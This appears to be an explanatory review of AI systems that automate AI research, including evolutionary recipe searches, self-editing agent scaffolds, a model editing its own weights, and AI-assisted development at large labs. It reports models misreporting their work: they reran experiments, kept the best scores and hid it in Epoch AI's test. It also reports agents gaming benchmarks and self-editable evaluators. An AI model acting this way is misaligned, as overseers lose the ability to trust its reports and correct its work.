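ASI-Evolve first tested each design in a model with about 20 million parameters. Promising designs moved up to 340 million, and five of them finally to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. Over 1,773 rounds, 105 designs beat DeltaNet at the middle size. The table shows how the five finalists and two human designs compared with DeltaNet at the largest size, in percentage points of average accuracy:

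| Design | Benchmarks used in the search | Held-out benchmarks | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Mamba2 (human) | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |

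Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best design gained 0.97 points, nearly three times as much as Mamba2. But most of that gain came on the benchmarks that guided the search. HierGateNet is arguably the more convincing discovery, since it gained almost as much on new benchmarks as on those used in the search. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, did worse than DeltaNet here, so differences of half a point may depend on details of the setup. The new designs may also run slowly, because the search did not produce optimized kernels for them.

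### Better data and better algorithms

In the data search, ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning web text, such as what to delete and what to keep. It tested each set of rules by cleaning 500 sample documents and having a language model rate 50 of the results from 1 to 10, instead of training a model on the data. After the search, Xu and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on the data. The average score across 18 benchmarks was 40.17 with the original data, 44.13 with the cleaned data, and 42.42 with DCLM, the best of the human-made datasets they compared.

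Four multiple-choice tests account for almost 90% of the improvement over the original data. On each of them, the model trained on the original data did little better than guessing. On MMLU, for example, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. The average gain across the other 14 benchmarks was about 0.6 points. Part of the improvement from the cleaned data may therefore be greater skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

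The third search looked for a replacement for GRPO. One of the new algorithms compares each response's reward with those of the other responses one at a time, instead of with the group average:

A_i = average over all j ≠ i of tanh(R_i − R_j)

The tanh function compresses large differences, so a single extreme reward has less influence. The algorithm also randomly drops some of the word fragments that would affect the update most, to keep the model from relying too heavily on particular words.

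Over 300 rounds, ten algorithms beat GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. Three also did significantly better on a 14-billion-parameter model in all subjects tested. The best raised accuracy on OlympiadBench, a large set of competition problems, from 45.9% to 51.0%. The paper gives more prominence to a rise from 20.0% to 31.7% on AIME 2024, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is between three and four problems.

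Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved entire learning rules in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the rules, and the researchers forbade several standard mechanisms so that the search couldn't just rediscover them. They tested each rule by training small networks five times on each of five control tasks, such as balancing a pole. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a run of ten generations took almost two weeks.

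The best rules were competitive with standard algorithms but not consistently better. One rule scored 248 on a swimming task, where the best standard algorithm scored 95, but 1,604 on a walking task, where the best standard algorithm scored 4,595. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as new combinations of known mechanisms. Nobody has tested them on language models, which are much larger and have very different tasks.

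### A-Evolve-Training and the misleading score

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, ran the search on a much larger model. Their system post-trained an open Nvidia model, Nemotron, with 30 billion parameters, for a public contest on logic puzzles. Each round used eight identical coding agents. One repeated the baseline to measure random variation, while the others each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. Two further agents summarized the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round. The rounds went as follows:

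| Round | Internal score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The top human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000.

In the third round, the agents found ways to do much better on equation puzzles, the model's apparent weakness. The internal score jumped, but the contest score barely moved. The system then revised its instructions to ask for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the contest score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. This produced the best result of the campaign.

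Shi and colleagues seem somewhat generous in regarding this as evidence that such a system can make discoveries as well as optimize. The agent that wrote the instructions already had fixed rules to prioritize the contest score over the internal one and to treat a gap between them as a warning. The agents did work out where the internal score was misleading and what to try instead, which is useful. But the system read the contest leaderboard after each round to guide its search, so 0.86 is not a fully independent test result.

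The recipe improved from round to round. Every round started from the same base model and code, which people had prepared and checked, and carried forward only written instructions and lessons. Shi and colleagues had first tried letting specialized agents build on each other's intermediate results, but unintended differences accumulated until they could not tell which changes had helped. Restarting solved this problem, but it also means that the four rounds did not build on each other's models.

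### Who searched and who was trained

| Experiment | Model that searched | Model that received the training | Did the trained model take over the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, evolutionary search | Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 | Models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters | No |
| Si and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, using ordinary GRPO | Yes, but its best ideas did not improve |
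| ASI-Evolve | Existing language models | New models with up to 14 billion parameters | No |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus | Small control networks | No |
| A-Evolve-Training | Existing coding agents | Nemotron, 30 billion parameters | No |

None of these experiments used a recipe discovered by the search to train the searching model or a successor that takes over the search. In most cases this would have been impossible, since a 124-million-parameter language model can't do research and a network that balances a pole can't write code. The press has sometimes suggested otherwise. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve as creating better versions of itself, but also quotes its lead author, Xu Weixian, saying that people always propose the purpose and core ideas of the experiments.

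The 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model is large enough to try designing training recipes, as Qwen3-30B did for Si and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues trained Nemotron on logic puzzles, and it's unclear whether that would make it any better at this task. OpenAI has gone further internally by having GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

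### Epoch AI's test

Most of the searches above started from baselines that left plenty of room for improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI examined whether an AI agent could independently invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen.

The human-designed method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model one number for each attempt, with no information about what went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, reassesses each word of the attempt. Training then moves the model towards those revised judgements, so it learns which parts of an answer to change.

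GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. They had to do the whole project themselves, from the first idea to the write-up. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the method slowed training, which was considerable, and excluded gains from outside the intended task. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

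Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above a typical run on average, even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them at all. Both also overstated how original their methods were. An automated loop that relied on such reports could add useless changes to its training recipe, so people have to check the results, which reduces the benefit of automation.

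Newer models did better but still didn't match the paper's results. By the time Epoch AI finished the write-up, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were available, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partially rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So the models had trouble making a known method work, as well as inventing it.

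The test may be somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch AI compared them with a human project that had succeeded. Many human research projects with the same budget would also fail to produce anything as good as SDPO. The test also included only one task, which only two models attempted without knowing the answer. The results are good evidence that these models couldn't reliably make as much progress as a successful paper, but weaker evidence that they are worse than a typical researcher.

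Other results suggest that agents do best when they can adjust an existing recipe and measure the effect. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to find a better mix of training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The best mix that people had found, after more than 200,000 H100-hours of experiments, had an average score of 58.8%. The agent raised this to 62.8%, although it could draw on what they had learned.

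Agents did much worse without a clear score to improve. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. An evolutionary search avoids some of these problems because its program forces it to keep trying, but it needs an evaluator, which open-ended research often lacks.

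### Why a recipe may fail on a larger model

If a search finds a training recipe that clearly improves a small model, developers of a leading model would still need to know whether it works at hundreds or thousands of times the scale. Si and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that their best ideas may not transfer to larger models or other datasets.

One reason is that two recipes can improve at different rates as models grow. Researchers often approximate a model's loss with a formula such as

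L = E + a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and a and b depend on the recipe. A new recipe might lower a, which helps at every size, but also lower b, which makes it benefit less from growth. In this invented example, E is 1.7, N is in units of 100 million parameters, the old recipe has a = 1.5 and b = 0.10, and the new one has a = 1.4 and b = 0.08:

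| Parameters | Loss with the old recipe | Loss with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| 1 billion | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| 10 billion | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| 100 billion | 2.45 | 2.51 |

The new recipe beats the old one by a clear margin at the model size used in the search, but does worse at the size it is meant for. Testing at only one size would not reveal this.

Improvements found in short training runs may also not help longer ones. A change that speeds up early learning is valuable in a 25-minute run, but a run lasting months might reach the same point without it. Data recipes have a similar problem. ASI-Evolve's cleaning reduced 672 billion tokens to 504 billion, which was enough for its 500-billion-token test. A longer run would have to repeat text or find more, and some of the discarded text might then have been worth keeping.

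Choosing the best of hundreds of candidates makes small results look better than they are, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Its settings may also suit only one particular model. Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment at small scale, but Shi and colleagues point out that with a 30-billion-parameter model, each repeat is another full training run.

ASI-Evolve provides some direct evidence on whether gains found in small models carry over to larger ones. Only three of the ten algorithms that beat GRPO at 4 billion parameters passed the test at 14 billion, but that test also covered more subjects, so size may not explain all seven failures. Of the five architectures chosen for the largest test, at 1.3 billion parameters, four kept at least part of their advantage and one lost almost all of it. Small experiments are therefore still useful for deciding what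 to test next.

Searching directly on the large model avoids the problem but allows far fewer attempts. A-Evolve-Training could test at most 32 candidates over four rounds, including repeats of the baseline, while Si and colleagues tested 800 ideas in a single pre-training search. Small models remain attractive for this reason. Anthropic, for example, chose models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters for an automated research project partly because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

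A compromise is to test promising recipes on increasingly large models and check whether the advantage lasts, but the compute required grows quickly. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, allots 18,432 H100-hours per run for a task with models ranging from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters. By comparison, the whole 800-idea search by Si and colleagues needed only about 2,700 GPU-hours of training. Even the largest model in the OpenRSI task is still far smaller than a leading model.

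## Agents that rewrite their own code and models that edit their own weights

Unlike a new training recipe, a new agent scaffold only requires editing ordinary code, and the changed agent can start on the next edit immediately. Since 2025, several groups have built agents that improve their own scaffolds. These edits don't change the model inside the agent, so some later systems also train the model. In November 2026, a group from six US universities had a model edit its own weights without training.

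### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a deliberately simple coding agent. It consisted of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Their system, which they released in May 2025, keeps an archive of agents that at first contains only this one. It then repeats four steps:

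1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it moves on to 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents then attempt another 140.
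4. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system keeps weaker agents because a change may help only later. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score had risen from 14.0% to 38.0%, so the gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figures come from tasks that the search used, so they may be somewhat inflated too.

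The agents mostly improved their own tools and workflows. Their changes let them view part of a file, replace a single passage without rewriting the whole file, and have a model pick the best of several attempts at a task.

Zhang and colleagues also removed each of the two main ideas in turn. In one version, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote all the modifications. Progress was good at first but soon slowed. This is the most important comparison for self-improvement because it indicates that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made all later progress harder. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

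A SWE-bench run takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000, while TTT-Discover costs about $500 per problem. Testing presumably accounts for much of the $22,000, since every child agent has to attempt dozens of programming tasks.

### What a frozen model limits

The Darwin Gödel Machine would pass all four tests for a self-improvement loop if the tests applied to scaffolds instead of weights. The agent that searches is the one that changes, the changes persist, they make the agent better at searching, and the process runs for many turns. But nothing it finds affects the training of any model. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for future work because training a model takes so much computation.

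This puts a rough ceiling on what the loop can achieve. Suppose the model solves a task on 20% of its attempts. A scaffold that makes five independent attempts and always recognises a correct one would succeed about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). If the model never solves the task, more attempts won't help. The ceiling is only rough because better tools can also raise the success rate of a single attempt. Still, each improvement of this type leaves less for the next one to add.

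Like HarnessTTT's scaffolds, the one that Zhang and colleagues evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained useful with a different model. When they replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 19.0% of the tasks, so the higher score depended on the evolved scaffold as well as the newer model.

The other limit is that the agents can't change the human-written rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. They also can't change the benchmark, although in a side experiment one agent raised its score by gaming the test. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the method so that agents can also modify the procedure for proposing and applying modifications, but it too keeps the weights frozen.

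### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the plausible assumption that agents that do better on coding tests are also better at improving themselves, since both tasks are programming. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first posted in October 2025, tested this and found that it holds only weakly. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that improved little, while some mediocre agents had descendants that did very well.

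Their system judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure is the clade's overall success rate:

successes of the agent and its descendants ÷ all tests taken by the agent and its descendants

Here is an invented example in which every agent takes ten tests:

| | Own score | Scores of its two children | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6/10 | 5/10, 4/10 | 15/30 = 50% |
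| Agent B | 5/10 | 7/10, 8/10 | 20/30 = 67% |

A search guided by an agent's own score would tend to build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to build on B. For each clade, it draws a plausible success rate at random, with a wider range for clades that have few test results. It then builds on the agent whose clade has the highest draw, so a new line can be chosen before it has many results. The system decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

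Wang and colleagues compared the guides by calculating how well each one correlated with the best score reached by any of an agent's descendants. A perfect guide would have a correlation of 1, and a useless one would have 0. SICA is another agent that edits its own code.

| Guide used by | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

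These figures are weighted towards agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade measure's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444, though on Polyglot it rises to 0.873. So the clade measure is probably a better guide, but it's unclear by how much.

The effect on final results was modest. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and had a budget of 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, only two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%. SICA reached 50.0%, although it broke down partway through. The saving in computation is more convincing, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, but part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

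In a larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, slightly ahead of the best human-designed agent with the same model. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the stronger GPT-5 then raised the score to 48.8%, a gain of 8.7 points, compared with 5.3 from the entire search.

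Wang and colleagues' finding also matters for loops that change weights. If a laboratory keeps whichever version of a model scores highest on a benchmark, it may discard the one that would have produced better successors. Checking for this requires following each version's successors, which takes much more compute when every successor has to be trained.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

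SEAL, from June 2025, was a forerunner of systems that let a model influence its own weights. The model writes its own fine-tuning data and chooses training settings, in packages called self-edits. Given an article, for example, the model could write out facts that follow from it and then train on them. Reinforcement learning first teaches the model to write useful self-edits. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, point out that ordinary training still changes the weights. SEAL's model therefore does not choose which weights to alter.

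In May 2026, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, combined this kind of training with scaffold changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record of an agent's work, and then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or has the agent's model, gpt-oss-120b, trained by reinforcement learning. It also picks the training method. On all three tasks, it started with the scaffold and switched to training once progress stalled:

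| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, frozen weights | With trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Chinese criminal cases to 191 charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| TriMul kernel (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Correcting gene-activity measurements (score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training seems to help a lot in these results, but the comparison in each row has a problem. On the legal task, Hebbar and colleagues rewarded the model during training on the same test questions they used for its final score. On TriMul, the search with frozen weights was unusually weak. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment, the same model reached about 2,061 microseconds without training when it could build on its earlier solutions. Training probably did improve the kernel, but by roughly a factor of two instead of twelve.

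On the gene task, the improvement came from two added lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Hebbar and colleagues think the lines reflect biological knowledge that the weights gained in training, because no earlier scaffold had included them. They may be right, but the lines are so simple that a longer search with the original weights might also have found them.

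SIA also weakens the loop by separating the two roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes all the decisions about how to improve the agent but is never trained. The agent's model gets better at its task but plays no part in those decisions.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (HASE; Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes this division by training a single 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, that both solves the task and edits its own scaffold. During an attempt, the model can change its prompt or tools for that attempt only. It is rewarded for the solution it then submits, not for the edit itself. At the end of each phase, a fixed program tests the most promising edits and keeps the best one for all attempts in the next phase.

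The clearest evidence that training the model mattered comes from the Heilbronn problem, which here means placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. HASE levelled off at 0.0219 with frozen weights, but with training it reached 0.0361 by the eighth phase, about 65% higher. This compares two runs on a single problem, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

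On diagnosing diseases from descriptions of symptoms, HASE scored 87.0%, matching a system that used the much larger gpt-oss-120b and had Claude Code write its scaffolds. Qwen3-8B scored 59.4% with just five examples in its prompt. These results don't separate the effect of better tools for looking up similar cases from the effect of training.

HASE can also edit its own evaluator, which would normally make cheating easy. Luo and colleagues tested it on circle packing, starting with an evaluator that didn't check whether circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model soon reached a score of 35.46, while the best valid packings of 26 circles score about 2.636. At the end of each phase, an outside evaluator that the model can't edit checks some of the solutions. The model gets a reward for changing its own evaluator only if the change makes the two evaluators agree more closely. After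 two repairs to the evaluator, HASE reached a valid score of 2.635983. This approach depends on having a reliable outside test, and if it's practical to run that test on every solution, there's little reason to let the model edit another.

HASE is one of the few systems in which a single model searches, changes its scaffold and learns from the results over several turns. But each run trains a small model for one task. Ma and colleagues object that training the same model to design the scaffold and solve the task ties the designer to the solver, and requires access to the solver's weights. Their system, HarnessTTT, therefore trains only the scaffold designer. *Evo²* (2026) also trains only the designer, and uses the updated designer in later rounds of the search.

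### A model that edits its own weights

In a preprint posted on 16 November 2026, Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights directly instead of training it. They asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to fix whatever was making it fail at mathematics problems. The model could write Python code to read and change its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to answer practice problems or examine its internal activity. The software blocked every tool for ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change itself.

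The model's main weakness was that it often failed to end its answers. In one session with a short length limit, 80.5% of its answers reached the limit before finishing, while 96% of those it finished were correct. Under the longer limit used for the final tests, it in one case repeated a single sentence 549 times.

In that session, the model recorded its internal activity on 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, or vector. The model took the difference between the two averages at layer 8, which gave it a direction u pointing from "finishes" to "doesn't finish". It then changed two of the layer's weight matrices using the formula

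W ← W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

If u has length 1, multiplying by u uᵀ keeps only the part of the layer's output that lies along u. The formula therefore weakens that part by 5%. A matrix that would have added 2.0 units along u now adds 1.9, and its output in perpendicular directions doesn't change.

The model had first tried similar edits in later layers but dropped them because they made its answers worse. The edit at layer 8 did better in all three of the model's own tests. Fan and colleagues then compared the original and edited models on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a gain that only just passed their test for statistical significance.

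### Eight sessions that did not build on each other

The larger gains came from a second set of sessions with an extra check. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested it on practice problems that the model couldn't see. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times:

| Session | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after the edit |
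|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% | about 57.7% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 61.3% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 63.8% |

The edits in sessions 2 and 8 were clearly better than chance, but the one in session 1 was not. If the five withdrawals count as zero, the average gain was about 1.4 points per session, which is still quite good for a few hours on one GPU.

The model in use only got better over the eight sessions, as Fan and colleagues emphasise, but the gains did not compound. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the 6.6-point gain in session 8 did not build on the 4.0-point gain in session 2. If the sessions were independent, three different results would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

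In a real second turn, the edited model would run the next session on its own edited weights. Fan and colleagues list this as future work. The gains probably would not simply add up, because the edits so far address the same fault, a failure to stop, and a model that already stops reliably has nothing more to gain from fixing it. The best edit raised a single setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. In these layers, the setting helps control how quickly the memory of earlier text fades, so the change may make it easier to break out of a repeated sentence.

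The edit also can't have taught the model much mathematics, since it amounts to adding one number in many places. It let the model use ability it already had, much as a better scaffold does. Changing how the model generates text, for example by penalising repetition, might fix some of the same failures without editing the weights.

### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and only 10% of its attempts to run code worked. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights. Its own tests showed that the noise had broken the model, but it undid the edits only at the end. The 9-billion model also added noise but submitted the edited weights, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

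They conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Unlike the smaller models, the larger one measured its own activity and dropped edits that failed. But each smaller model was tested in only one session, and the 27-billion-parameter model's successful session used a shorter limit on answers, which let it run more tests. With the same limit as the others, it withdrew its edit and ended unchanged.

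A second experiment compared the models under more equal conditions. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong random noise, which reduced the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. They then asked an undamaged copy of the model to find and repair the fault. The copy found that one matrix contained a value 1,397 times larger than its typical value, and capped extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55.0%, so capping the other 19 lowered accuracy. None of the smaller models repaired any of the damage.

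The repair also worked on image problems, although the model had tested it only on text. This is impressive debugging, but a healthy model did the reasoning. The researchers had also planted the fault, and it was more conspicuous than a trained model's ordinary weaknesses, which rarely show up as a single enormous number.

### One model editing another

On 2 November 2026, two weeks before the preprint, researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, published a blog post describing how one model edited another's weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. GPT-6 Astra had traced the small model's endless repetition to one direction in its internal activity and removed that direction from two layers.

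The gain is much larger than the 6.6 points in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but the model that improved had no part in the search, as in Klarna's use of AlphaEvolve. The small model was also failing so often that stopping its repetition could make a very large difference. GPT-6 Astra failed to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model that rarely repeats itself.

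## AI-assisted model development at the large laboratories

Companies that develop leading language models run a much broader loop than these experiments do. Their staff use the current model to write code, run experiments and suggest changes. Some of that work goes into training the next model, which then takes over the same role. This is a successor loop, but the model makes thousands of ordinary contributions instead of producing one evolved program, and no single evaluator scores them. It is therefore much harder to tell how much a model's help improved its successor.

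### Who decides what at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more detail about this than its competitors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a company where Claude carries out most of the work and people choose most of the goals. One pass goes roughly like this:

1. Staff choose the problem. Claude can propose ideas, but Anthropic says it is still much weaker than people at judging which goals are worth pursuing.
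2. Claude works out a method and writes most of the code, while an engineer directs and reviews the work.
3. A separate Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the company's codebase. Engineers review code too, and they have become a bottleneck because Claude writes it so quickly.
4. Claude runs experiments. Researchers decide which results to trust and which ideas to drop.
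5. The company trains a later model with the accepted changes, and staff start using that model for the next round of work.

The third step is already partly automated. Anthropic estimates that the Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The fourth step may be harder to automate, since both models in Epoch AI's test overstated their own results.

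### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

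If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the engineer's entire former output. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more code by hand now than they did then. A better explanation, from Anthropic's footnotes, is that its method misses some of Claude's lines and that other software generates part of the remainder.

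Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

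### Claude as an experimenter

Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Later models are better at this kind of search, but the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic cautions against reading the result as a speedup of real training.

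The evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often improve on a bad decision, but researchers in a live session don't know in advance which decisions are bad.

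The most complete demonstration was a project on weak-to-strong supervision, which asks whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

This project scored each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered. The gap runs from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the gap ran from 60% to 80%, the strong model would score 64.6% with the humans' method and 79.4% with the agents'.

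This result is impressive, but the agents spent 800 hours on it, ten times the total for two people working 40 hours each. The agents cost only about $22.50 an hour. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The project shows that Claude can do a large part of the research needed to improve a model's training. It does not show Claude improving its own training, because Anthropic doesn't report using the method to train Claude.

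### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular measure of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with full autonomy. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that at level 3 AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from start to finish, given a high-level prompt, while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

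At level 5, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had not reached this level in any of the work that Anthropic measured. The term "leads" is weaker than it sounds because a person still writes the prompt that sets the goal.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from internal records such as Slack messages. It probably captures the direction of change better than the exact percentage. In the same month, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform, and automated monitors checked their actions.

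### What the other companies have stated

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

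OpenAI's agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). As recently as June, they put in less effort than people did. But an agent's workday may not produce as much as a person's. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though researchers had more computing power as well as better agents. Agents rarely did high-level planning.

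OpenAI's models have also helped generate training data for their successors. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that when GPT-5 launched in 2025, OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which one model helps generate training data for the next.

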